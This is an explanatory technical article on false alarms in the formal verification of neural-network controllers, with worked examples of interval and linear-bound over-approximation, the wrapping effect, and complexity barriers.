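# False alarms in the verification of learned controllers, and what they mean for training guided by a verifier

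## What a verifier of learned controllers can and cannot say

A controller is a rule that reads the state of a machine and chooses its next action. Engineers once wrote all such rules by hand, but many now train them, usually as neural networks. In reinforcement learning, where the network improves by trial and reward, the controller is usually called a policy. A trained controller may do well in every situation it met during training but badly in a new one. Formal verification is an attempt to rule out such failures. A program called a verifier takes the finished controller and a mathematical model of the machine, and searches for a proof that no permitted starting state leads to harm.

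The search can fail because the controller is dangerous. It can also fail when the controller is safe but the verifier's analysis is too coarse, and this second kind of failure is a false alarm.

### The closed loop and its requirements

The network alone is neither safe nor unsafe. Its action changes the state, the changed state is its next input, and errors can build up around this circle. Controller and machine together form the closed loop. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, write it for discrete time steps as

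x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))),

where x(t) is the state at step t, π is the controller and f is the model of how the machine responds. A verification problem also needs an initial set, which holds all the states from which the system may start, and a horizon, the number of steps or the time for which the proof must hold.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines two common requirements. To avoid an unsafe set, the system must stay outside it at every step up to the horizon, from every start in the initial set. To reach a goal set, the system must enter it at some step up to the horizon from every start, though the step may differ between starts. Below, "safe" means that the closed loop meets whichever requirement applies.

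A car keeping its distance is a simple case of the first. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which presents a yearly comparison of verifiers for neural-network controllers, includes it among 12 test problems. Taking the units as metres and seconds, the following car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, the car ahead at 32 to 32.2, and the gap between them is 79 to 100 metres. Then the car ahead brakes. Every tenth of a second, a small network reads the speeds and the gap and sets the following car's acceleration. For the next five seconds, the gap must not fall below 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds, which comes to about 52 metres at its initial speed. There are infinitely many possible starting states, so no number of simulations could test them all. All four verifiers in the comparison proved that the car keeps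 the required gap from every one of them, the slowest in about three seconds.

In one of the goal-reaching problems in the same collection, a simple model of a car has ten seconds to reach a small target region. Simulated runs reach it only at the last moment, and the verifier has to compute very precisely to prove that the car arrives in time.

### Reachable sets and over-approximations

The reachable set R(t) contains every state the closed loop can be in at step t, from any start in the initial set. R(0) is the initial set, and R(t+1) contains the states that f and π produce in one step from the states in R(t). If we knew R(t) exactly, we could verify the controller simply by checking whether R(t) touches the unsafe set. But after a few passes through the network and the nonlinear dynamics, no convenient formula describes the set's shape, and computing it exactly quickly becomes impractical.

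Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation O(t), a larger set of simpler shape that provably contains R(t). The verifier starts from the initial set and, at each step, encloses every state that f and π could produce from any state in O(t). Containment therefore carries over from step to step, but so do the effects of any extra states outside R(t), and later steps can enlarge this surplus.

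Let U be the unsafe set. Because R(t) lies inside O(t):

- if O(t) misses U at every step up to the horizon, R(t) misses U as well, and the controller is safe;
- if O(t) touches U at some step, the overlap may lie entirely in the surplus, and nothing follows about R(t).

For a goal set, the verifier checks whether O(t) lies wholly inside the goal. If it does, so does the true set R(t). If part of O(t) lies outside the goal, R(t) may or may not lie wholly inside it.

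An inconclusive check can still prove that the controller is safe for part of the run. If O(t) first touches U at step 64, the controller is safe for the first 63 steps. König and colleagues use this number of verified steps as a separate measure.

Chaudhury and colleagues give an example of the inconclusive case with a vehicle that must drive around two obstacles. For one of their controllers, all the sampled runs avoid the obstacles, but the computed sets overlap one of them. This strongly suggests a false alarm but does not prove it, because a run that was not sampled could still collide.

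Even a proof applies only to the model that was verified. In the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, three verifiers prove that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time, while a fourth, immrax, reports a violation along with a simulated run that misses the range. The results don't contradict each other, because they concern two different closed loops. The immrax team let the network react continuously, while the others held each action fixed until the next control step.

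### Truth and verdict

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe controller safe. It is complete if it proves every safe controller safe, given enough time. Over-approximation gives soundness by the argument above and generally gives up completeness. With two possible truths and two possible outcomes there are four combinations:

| | Verifier finds a proof | Verifier finds no proof |
|---|---|---|
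| **Controller is safe** | Correct proof | **False alarm** |
| **Controller is unsafe** | Impossible if the verifier is sound | Justified failure |

A user knows the verifier's verdict (the column) and wants to know whether the controller is safe (the row). If verification succeeds (left column), soundness guarantees that the controller is safe. If it fails (right column), the controller may be safe or unsafe, and the user needs further evidence. A real counterexample, meaning a concrete start from which the closed loop violates the requirement, shows that the controller is unsafe. A proof from a tighter verifier shows that it is safe and that the first failure was a false alarm.

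Both occur in Sasaki and colleagues' results for a double pendulum, whose angles and speeds each of two controllers has to keep within bounds. For the controller labelled "more robust", which faces the stricter bounds, three verifiers report a violation. In two of them, a run started from the highest permitted value of every variable leaves the bounds. For the "less robust" controller, CORA returns "unknown" after about six seconds. CROWN-Reach proves the same controller safe in 67 seconds by splitting the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach does so in 14 minutes with 72 pieces. If those two programs are sound, CORA's result was a false alarm.

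Some verification failures have not been classified as either false alarms or real violations. A spacecraft-docking controller in the same collection must keep its speed under a limit that depends on its distance from the target. CORA and JuliaReach both fail to verify this, though simulated runs look fine to both teams, and JuliaReach finds a proof when the range of initial velocities is halved. The margin is small, since at the worst corner of the initial set the craft already moves at 0.396 against a limit of 0.403. A false alarm seems likely, but nobody in the comparison has proved the requirement for the full initial set or found a run that violates it.

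The "impossible" cell of the table also deserves some caution, because soundness is a property of the method on paper, and a program that implements the method can contain mistakes or rounding errors. The organisers of the main competition for verifying neural networks in isolation plan for this in their scoring. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

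### Names for an inconclusive result

There is no agreed word for the right-hand column. Sasaki and colleagues use three verdicts: verified, falsified and unknown. To falsify a requirement with CORA, for example, its developers first simulate random runs; if one violates the requirement, they confirm it by a rigorous set computation around that run, since ordinary simulation is subject to numerical error. "Unknown" then means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a violating run. (The symbols can mislead even so. In the table for immrax, a satellite-style attitude controller carries the mark for "falsified", while the accompanying text describes the problem as verified.)

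The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe separates properties that hold from properties shown to be violated by a counterexample, and gives no points for "unknown", a timeout or a crash. The organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. A timeout is not evidence about safety either way, because the verifier might have found a proof or a violation a minute later.

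König and colleagues use two verdicts, "safe" and "unsafe", for controllers in the form of decision trees. They state that "safe" is always a proof and that "unsafe" may be inaccurate. Elsewhere their wording is less careful. They call the computed regions that leave the safe set "counterexamples" and describe them as states the controller can reach, which an over-approximation does not establish. Some of these regions may contain only spurious counterexamples, which are violating states that exist in the over-approximation but not in the closed loop. Readers of this literature therefore have to check whether an "unsafe" verdict comes with a concrete violating run, because without one it means only "not proved".

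### Origins in interval arithmetic and program analysis

Computing with guaranteed enclosures is much older than learned controllers. Interval arithmetic, which the American mathematician Ramon Moore set out in *Interval Analysis* (1966), replaces a single number with a range [a, b], and each operation returns a range that contains every possible result. Adding [a, b] to [c, d], for instance, gives [a + c, b + d]. Moore's readers wanted rigorous bounds on rounding and measurement errors. One interval for each state variable makes a box, the simplest shape for an over-approximation.

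Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, built a general theory of such approximations for computer programs. Patrick Cousot's informal introduction, *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, draws the possible executions of a program as curves and the errors as a forbidden zone. The analyser covers all the curves with a larger region it can compute. Cousot defines a false alarm as the case where this region meets the forbidden zone but none of the curves do. The table above shows the same phenomenon for runs of a closed loop. Testing, by contrast, examines only some of the executions, so it can miss real errors. Cousot adds that no automatic method can be free of false alarms for programs in general, because the underlying questions are undecidable. That argument does not carry over directly to a fixed network with a fixed horizon, where the usual obstacle is the amount of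 computation an exact answer requires.

False alarms can become rare in a narrow enough field. Astrée, an analyser from the Cousots' group in Paris, targets control software written in C. Intervals alone are too imprecise for such programs, so its designers added many other kinds of approximation suited to them. According to the project's page, *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 it proved fully automatically that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of code, contains no run-time errors. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues report in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* that it has produced proofs for complex software of this sort without a single false alarm. Such proofs rule out run-time errors like division by zero, but they do not show that the aircraft flies safely.

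Serious work on closed loops with neural networks began in the late 2010s. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) discusses only four earlier methods. The *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, the first in the series that includes Sasaki and colleagues' comparison, appeared the same year. Julian and Kochenderfer divide the state space into small boxes, use a network verifier to find every action the network could choose in each box, and then compute which boxes the system could enter next. One of their examples is an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. At one point on the slope, full power barely overcomes gravity. If the boxes there are too large, the computed set allows the car to stay in the same box forever, so the proof that it reaches the top fails even though the real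 car moves slowly upward. Julian and Kochenderfer kept dividing such boxes until the computed set no longer allowed the car to stay in any of them. They ended with 341,523 boxes and, for the car without disturbances, a proof that it reaches the top from every starting state.

Later verifiers rely less on using many boxes. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric set, like a parallelogram or a hexagon in the plane, that can lie at an angle to the axes. It can therefore keep a linear relation between variables, such as "the faster the car, the further along it is", which a box discards. Linear bound propagation deals with the network itself. For each operation in the network, it finds one linear function that is never above the true output and one that is never below it over the given range of inputs, then uses these to compute linear bounds on the network's action. CROWN is the best-known method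 of this type. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that took first place in Ladner and colleagues' competition, combines CROWN with a systematic splitting of the problem into smaller cases.

None of these shapes is tightest everywhere. König and colleagues point out that linear dynamics add no surplus to a zonotope, but a decision tree cuts it into pieces that are no longer zonotopes and need a new enclosure. The tree cuts boxes exactly, but the dynamics then add surplus. The researchers used boxes to verify the balancing of a pole on a cart and zonotopes for a car in a valley.

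## Calculations by hand: how a safe controller fails

Two of the several causes of surplus in an over-approximation are simple enough to work out on paper. In both examples below, a line or two of algebra proves the controller safe, but an ordinary verifier raises a false alarm. One system has a single state variable and a network of two neurons. The other has two state variables, and its false alarm occurs even though the controller is simple enough for the verifier to bound its action exactly.

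### Lost dependence

Take a machine whose state is one number x, which may start anywhere between −1 and 1. At each step the controller adds an action u:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t).

The controller is a network with two rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the commonest kind of artificial neuron. A ReLU passes a positive input on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The action is

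u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

If x is positive, the first term is −x and the second is zero. If x is negative, the first term is zero and the second is −x. Either way u = −x, so x reaches 0 in one step from any start and stays there. The controller therefore easily meets a requirement that x be within 0.6 of zero after one step.

Over the initial set [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU's output by [0, 1]. It therefore bounds the action by [−1, 0] + [0, 1] = [−1, 1] and the next state by [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. The true set of next states is a single point, but the computed set is twice as wide as the initial set, so verification fails.

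The upper end, 2, comes from adding x = 1 to u = 1, but the controller chooses u = 1 only when x = −1. Interval arithmetic keeps the ranges of x and u and discards the relation between them. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) calls this the dependency problem. When a variable appears several times in a calculation, interval arithmetic treats each appearance as a separate variable. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives an example without a network. With x, y and z all in [−1, 1], it adds 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z. The x and y terms cancel, so the sum is 2 + z and lies in [1, 3], but interval arithmetic gives [−5, 9].

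A closed loop is especially prone to this error because the state appears at least twice, once in the machine's motion and once as the input to the controller. A good controller makes these two appearances cancel. *ReachNN* (2019), which presents a verifier based on polynomials, raises the same objection to earlier methods that computed only an interval of possible actions and passed it to the reachability analysis. Those methods lose the action's dependence on the state variables at every control step. In our example, the computed set doubles in width at each step and reaches [−1024, 1024] after ten steps.

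### The triangle relaxation

Linear bound propagation keeps some of the dependence, because it bounds each neuron by linear functions of its input instead of by two numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the rule for a ReLU whose input z lies in [a, b]. If b ≤ 0 the output is exactly 0, and if a ≥ 0 it is exactly z. Only when the interval has zero in its interior does the verifier need an approximation:

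- the upper bound is the straight line from (a, 0) to (b, b), which is b(z − a)/(b − a);
- the lower bound is αz, where the slope α may be any number from 0 to 1.

For a = −1 and b = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Together with the ReLU itself it encloses a triangle:

```
                            * (1, 1)
                        . /
                    .   /
                .     /
            .       /
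        .         /
    *___________*
 (-1, 0)      (0, 0)
```

The triangle's solid edges are the ReLU, and its dotted edge is the upper line. The triangle contains every input-output pair the neuron can produce, along with many it cannot. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle includes every value from 0 to 1/2.

Now apply the rule to the controller. ReLU(x) is at least αx, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. To bound the next state from above, we replace the neuron with a minus sign by its lower bound and the neuron with a plus sign by its upper bound:

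x + u ≤ x − αx + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x.

The right-hand side is at most 1/2 + |1/2 − α| over [−1, 1]. Exchanging the two neurons gives the lower end of the range in the same way. A slope α of 0 or 1 therefore gives [−1, 1], which does not prove the requirement, while a slope of 1/2 gives [−0.5, 0.5], which does.

The usual rule of thumb doesn't give that slope. Standard CROWN sets α to 1 if b is at least as large as |a|, and to 0 otherwise (LeCates and Wu, 2026, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*). Here b = |a| = 1, so both neurons get slope 1 and the verifier raises a false alarm. The refinement α-CROWN starts from these slopes and adjusts them by gradient descent until the final bounds stop improving. In our example it would reach 1/2, since the bound has only one minimum. In a deep network, a poor slope in an early layer loosens the bounds in every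 later layer, and gradient descent can stop at different slopes. LeCates and Wu compared their program with auto_LiRPA, another implementation of the same method, on 11 sets of benchmark problems. The average widths of the bounds were mostly close, but on one set they were 43.4 and 48.4. Whether a safe controller passes can therefore depend on which implementation the user runs.

No choice of slopes makes the range narrower than [−0.5, 0.5], because at x = 0 the triangles allow the first neuron to output 0 while the second outputs 1/2. The triangles bound each neuron separately, so they don't capture the fact that the two are never both active.

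Splitting the initial set at 0 makes the linear bounds exact. On [0, 1] the first neuron is always active and the second is always inactive, so the next state is x − x + 0 = 0. The next state is also 0 on [−1, 0]. The split helps plain interval bounds much less, because [0, 1] + [−1, 0] is still [−1, 1]. Dividing the initial set into ten equal pieces narrows the interval bounds to [−0.2, 0.2], and they reach zero only in the limit as the pieces shrink.

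Since doubling the initial set doubles every number in the calculation, the results carry over directly to later steps:

| Method | Half-width after 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True set | 0 | 0 |
| Intervals | 2 | 1,024 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Linear bounds after splitting at 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the standard slopes, the computed set never changes size, so this verifier cannot prove that the state gets any closer to zero, however many steps it runs.

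A single neuron without a ReLU can also compute u = −x, and it would have avoided this difficulty because linear bounds are exact for it. Two controllers can therefore choose the same action in every state and still get different verdicts from the same verifier. Something similar happens with trained networks. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for a simple vehicle whose sampled runs almost coincide, but CROWN's bounds are much tighter for one than for the other. The difference comes from the training loss discussed later.

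### The wrapping effect

The rotating system has two state variables, x1 and x2. At each step the closed loop turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin and shrinks it by a tenth. Written out, with 0.9 · cos 45° = 0.636:

x1(t+1) = 0.636 x1(t) − 0.636 x2(t)

x2(t+1) = 0.636 x1(t) + 0.636 x2(t)

or x(t+1) = A x(t) for short. The controller's share of this is a linear function of the state, so there is no ReLU to relax, and the verifier can treat each step as a single linear map without losing any dependence inside it. The initial set is the square [−1, 1]², and the system is safe if |x1| and |x2| never exceed 2.

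The controller is safe for every horizon. Turning the state does not change its distance from the origin, and shrinking it reduces that distance. The farthest starting points are the corners of the initial square, at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41, so no later state can be farther from the origin.

Suppose that the verifier's over-approximation at each step is a box. The half-widths are:

| Step | True reachable set | Boxed after every step |
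|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2.62 |

At step 3 the box crosses the limit of 2, and the verifier raises a false alarm. The true set never extends beyond 1.27 after the start.

The surplus comes from the empty corners of each box. After one step, the true set is a square standing on its tip, with its four corners on the axes at 1.27. The smallest box around it also has a half-width of 1.27, but the box's corners, at (1.27, 1.27) and its mirror images, are 1.8 from the origin, where no state can be. The next turn carries those empty corners onto the axes at 0.9 · 1.8 = 1.62, where they determine the size of the new box. The new box also has empty corners, which the third turn carries to 2.06, so the "unsafe" states at step 3 come from points that the system never visited.

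This growth is called the wrapping effect because each step wraps a tilted set in an upright box. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the width of the upright box around a square turned by any angle θ as |cos θ| + |sin θ| times the width of the square. At 45 degrees that factor is √2, so the rotating system's boxes grow by a factor of 0.9 · √2 ≈ 1.273 each step while the set inside them shrinks. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the set.

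Smaller steps make the overestimate worse. In a pure rotation through one full circle, without the shrinking, eight turns of 45 degrees widen the box by a factor of 16, and thirty-six turns of 10 degrees widen it by a factor of about 199. As the turns get smaller, the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535. Krukowski and colleagues point out the same effect for differential equations in general, where a user who shortens the time step for a more accurate answer gets a larger overestimate from naive boxing.

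*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the general rule for linear systems. The matrix A governs the true states, while |A|, which is A with its minus signs removed, governs the widths of the boxes. Positive and negative entries can therefore cancel in the true states but not in the widths. The long-run growth factor of each is the spectral radius ρ of its matrix, the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues. Whenever ρ(A) is below 1 and ρ(|A|) is above 1, the system settles down while its boxes grow forever. For the rotating system, ρ(A) is 0.9 and ρ(|A|) is 1.273. Revol's example is a digital filter whose output settles near 14. Its ρ(A) is 0.95 and its ρ(|A|) is 2.21, and the computed interval is 117 wide after ten steps and about 10³³ wide after a hundred.

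Boxing after each layer of a network has the same effect. Krukowski and colleagues prove that a randomly chosen rotation in n dimensions widens a box by a factor of about √(2n/π), which is roughly 8 for a layer with 100 neurons. Boxing after each of three such layers gives a factor of about 500, although the smallest box around the final output is only about 8 times as wide as the input. The theorem covers layers without ReLUs, so it doesn't describe trained networks exactly, but it shows that boxes can grow this way without any nonlinearity.

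Lost dependence and wrapping can occur together. In the rotating system, if a verifier encloses the action in a box before adding it to the state, the half-width doubles at every step instead of growing by a factor of 1.273. The box reaches the limit of 2 at step 1 and exceeds it at step 2, where it reaches 4, so the false alarm comes one step earlier.

Linear bounds alone do not remove wrapping. They preserve linear relations within a step, but the standard procedure that Li and colleagues describe starts the next step from a box, which discards those relations. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls this step-by-step procedure concrete reachability analysis. Symbolic analysis instead represents several steps in one calculation, which requires a lot of computation when there are many steps. Tilted shapes are another remedy, and tests of tighter verifiers should include both symbolic analysis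 and tilted shapes.

### Other sources of error

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) works backwards from the unsafe set and lists three sources of error in its methods: relaxing the network, approximating nonlinear dynamics, and enclosing sets of states in boxes. The errors from boxes compound when the method uses a new box at every step. A realistic closed loop has a few other sources of error.

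**Nonlinear dynamics.** Chaudhury and colleagues' vehicle moves by v cos θ along one axis at each step, where the network chooses the speed v and θ is the heading. A verifier has to bound both the cosine and the product. Li and colleagues give the best linear bounds for a product xy. When x and y both lie in [−1, 1], these bounds allow any value from −1 to 1 at the centre, where the true product is 0. When both lie in [−0.5, 0.5], they allow only −0.25 to 0.25. The error grows with the square of the set's width, and roughly the same is true for smooth curves such as the cosine. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) observe in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that the analysis must then deal with nonlinearity in the network and in the dynamics at once. Surplus from the network at one step widens the set over which the verifier has to approximate the dynamics at the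 next.

**Continuous time between control updates.** A physical machine keeps moving while its controller waits for the next reading. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) models this by holding the action fixed between updates while the state follows a differential equation. A proof of safety has to cover every moment of that interval. The path may bulge outwards between updates, so joining the sets at the two ends is not enough. For example, a point that swings through 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 bulges 0.076 beyond the straight line between its endpoints, so the verifier must pad its set by at least that much. The padding has to suffice for every state in the set, including the surplus ones. Shorter intermediate steps reduce the bulge (at half the angle it is a quarter as large), but each extra step can introduce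 more wrapping.

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, and the choice changes abruptly at a decision boundary. Suppose a controller adds 0.5 to x when x is negative and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. The true set is [0.02, 0.10], and the verifier's slightly larger set is [−0.02, 0.12]. The controller subtracts 0.5 from every point in the true set, so the true next set is [−0.48, −0.40]. The verifier's set crosses the boundary at 0, so the verifier must account for both actions. Subtracting gives values from −0.50 to −0.38, adding gives values from 0.48 to 0.50, and a single box around both is [−0.50, 0.50]. In one step, the verifier's excess width grows from 0.06 to 0.92.

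The box also fills the gap between the two parts. If a vehicle steers left of an obstacle from some states and right of it from others, the obstacle lies in that gap, and the verifier raises a false alarm. A verifier can keep the parts separate, but it must then track each one, including those that contain no real state, and the number of parts can double at every crossing.

**Rounding.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the ends of an interval are slightly wrong. Kearfott (2018) explains the classical remedy in interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower end down and every upper end up. The computed range is then slightly wider than the exact one and contains it. Many current network verifiers don't do this. LeCates and Wu state that their program, like other leading tools, uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

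The surplus is negligible in a single step, but it grows along with the rest of the box. In the rotating system, boxed at every step, a surplus of 10⁻¹⁶ would reach size 1 after about 153 steps. To guard against rounding errors, the verifier in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses higher-precision arithmetic to recompute any simulated run that enters an unsafe set.

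### Steep controllers and long horizons

A simple model shows how these errors accumulate. Let s(t) be the surplus at step t, L the factor by which the verifier's calculation enlarges existing surplus in one step, and c the new error that each step adds. Then

s(t+1) = L · s(t) + c,

and if there is no surplus at the start, s(t) = c · (Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1) for any L other than 1. With c = 0.01 and L = 0.9, the surplus never exceeds 0.1, however long the horizon. With L = 1 it grows steadily and reaches 0.2 after 20 steps. With L = 1.273, the factor of the rotating system, it is 0.37 after ten steps and 4.5 after twenty. Doubling the horizon has multiplied the surplus by twelve. The factor L belongs to the verifier and the closed loop together, so a stable system offers no protection if the verifier's own factor is above 1.

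A steep controller, one whose action changes a lot when the state changes a little, tends to raise both L and c. Return to the one-variable system and scale the network's output by k, so that u = −kx. The next state is (1 − k)x. With k = 0.5 the state moves halfway to zero, and with k = 1.5 it overshoots to half the distance on the other side. The true sets shrink at the same rate, but the computed ones do not:

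| Half-width after 5 steps | True set | Linear bounds, best slopes | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.5x | 0.03 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| u = −1.5x | 0.03 | 0.24 | 98 |

Linear bounds happen to be exact for the gentle controller but are almost eight times too wide for the steep one, because the network's output weights multiply the gap in the triangle by k. When the state is exactly 0, the triangles leave the action uncertain by k/2 times the half-width of the set. Interval arithmetic is worse in both cases. It multiplies the half-width by 1 + k when the true factor is |1 − k|, so increasing k enlarges the computed set even where it shrinks the real one.

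*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) reports a related effect in a quite different kind of verifier, which works backwards in time from failure to find the states that lead to it. When this verifier has to replace the controller with a box of possible actions, it becomes more conservative the further that box extends beyond the controller's true range.

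The simple model is too optimistic in treating c as constant. The errors in products and smooth curves grow with the square of the set's width. Suppose that a controller shrinks a set of width w to 0.9w and the approximation adds 0.2w². A set of width 0.4 then becomes 0.392 and keeps shrinking, while a set of width 0.6 becomes 0.612 and grows without limit. The threshold is 0.5, and the controller is equally safe on both sides of it. Such a threshold might explain why JuliaReach could verify the spacecraft-docking controller only after its team had halved the range of initial velocities, though nobody has shown that it does.

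*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) records such an acceleration in Polar, a verifier that replaces the network by a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error, and does the same for the dynamics. In a four-step analysis of one closed loop, the network's error interval grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth, and that of the dynamics grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46. The paper concludes that most of the overestimation comes from the network. It uses the example to motivate a new way of training controllers, so the case is probably not typical, but it follows the pattern that the calculations above predict, in which a wider set makes the approximation of the network worse, which in turn widens the next set.

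## Theorems: which false alarms can be avoided, and at what cost

In the worked examples, splitting the set or choosing a different shape would have removed the false alarms, but no theorem shows that this works in general. For some systems, no verifier can be both sound and complete. For others, a complete verifier exists but may take impractically long, and the faster methods that replace it also have limits.

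### One network: complete but slow

Once we fix which ReLUs pass their input on and which return zero, the network is linear on the inputs that produce this pattern. If the requirement consists of linear inequalities, a linear program (a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly) will find any violation among those inputs. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so checking them all gives either a violating input or a proof that none exists. This method is complete, but 50 neurons already allow about 10¹⁵ patterns.

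More efficient methods skip most patterns, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Guy Katz and colleagues prove in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

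*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) shows where the difficulty comes from by constructing a network that imitates a logical formula, such as "(A or not B or C) and (not A or B or D)". Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and 1 − x stands for its negation. The first layer counts a value as true only if it is well above one half, so x and 1 − x never both count as true. Later layers combine these values into clauses, then into the whole formula. The output can become high only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output stays low could therefore also tell quickly whether any such formula can be satisfied.

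Even approximate bounds are hard to compute in the worst case. For networks whose output lies between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues prove that finding the range to within any error below 1/2 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. (With an error of 1/2 the task is trivial, because 1/2 is always an acceptable answer.) A wide safety margin therefore doesn't guarantee that a verifier will avoid false alarms. If the output must never exceed 0.99 and P ≠ NP, every fast sound verifier raises a false alarm for some network whose output never exceeds 0.01.

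A real counterexample is also easier to check than a proof of safety. One run of the network confirms the counterexample, whereas the proof may have to cover exponentially many cases.

These are worst cases, and a trained controller need not resemble them. Katz and colleagues' program is complete, and they used it on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. It could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could.

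Complete methods also exist for some closed loops. If the machine's dynamics are linear, T steps of the closed loop amount to one large ReLU network that contains T copies of the controller. Over ten steps, a controller with 20 neurons becomes a network with 200 neurons and up to 10⁶⁰ activation patterns.

### Hybrid systems: no complete method

A hybrid system moves continuously but also switches between modes, as a car with a gearbox does. *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (1995), by Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, shows that a program can decide whether such a system ever reaches a given state if the system is an initialized rectangular automaton. In these automata, each mode keeps every variable's rate of change within fixed limits, and a variable is reset whenever a switch changes the limits on its rate. Slight generalisations make the problem undecidable, which means that no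 program gives the right answer in every case. For example, it is undecidable for systems with a set of clocks that all run at the same speed and one stopwatch that the system can pause.

The proof, as Mitra notes in *Reachability analysis*, starts from two-counter machines. These programs can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it and test whether it is zero, but with two counters they can simulate any computer. The hybrid system stores the counts in its continuous variables and reaches a particular mode only if the program halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method decides whether a program halts.

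This makes false alarms unavoidable for such systems, because every sound verifier fails to prove some safe system safe, even with unlimited time. If a sound verifier eventually proved every safe system safe, we could run it alongside a search for violating runs. One of the two would always finish, which would decide an undecidable problem.

The result applies to a learned controller if the machine has modes of this kind and the requirement has no time limit. The second condition is necessary because the imitated program may run for any length of time. Verification is undecidable for such a machine even without the network.

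### The barrier for neuron-by-neuron relaxations

Fast verifiers avoid the search through patterns by enclosing each neuron separately. The best enclosure they can use is the triangle, which is the smallest convex set around the graph of a ReLU. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) brings the existing verifiers of this type into one framework and studies the tightest bounds the framework allows. For the two-neuron controller u = −x, a slope of 1/2 already gives these bounds.

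Salman and colleagues also tested how much the usual verifiers lose by not reaching this optimum. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the optimal bounds for image classifiers. These bounds did not much narrow the gap between the inputs that a verifier could prove safe and those for which PGD, a standard search for misclassified inputs, found no violation. Most of the gap therefore did not come from badly chosen slopes. Some of it may consist of violations that PGD missed. A controller with a few inputs may also behave differently from an image classifier with hundreds or thousands.

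The barrier assumes that the verifier treats a neuron's input as a single number, even when that number combines several variables. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by bounding each neuron as a function of all its inputs. An example is the larger of two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, which a network can compute as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

The triangle gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so the bound on the maximum, y + ReLU(x − y), is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when x = y = 1. But x is at most 1, so ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y. Adding y gives the correct bound, 1.

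Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, work through this example and then ask whether bounding many neurons jointly could make a verifier complete. They prove that it could not. In their counterexample, x and y range over [−1, 1] and the first layer computes

p = ReLU(−x − 1.5y − 0.5)

q = ReLU(−x + 1.5y − 0.5).

The possible pairs (p, q) form a small triangle at the origin with two thin arms along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |p − 1| + |q − 1|, which is at least 1 on these pairs. But any convex set that contains the tips of both arms also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0. A verifier that encloses each layer's possible values in a convex set therefore cannot prove that the output stays above 0.5, however many neurons it considers jointly. Increasing the output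 weights can make the error as large as we like.

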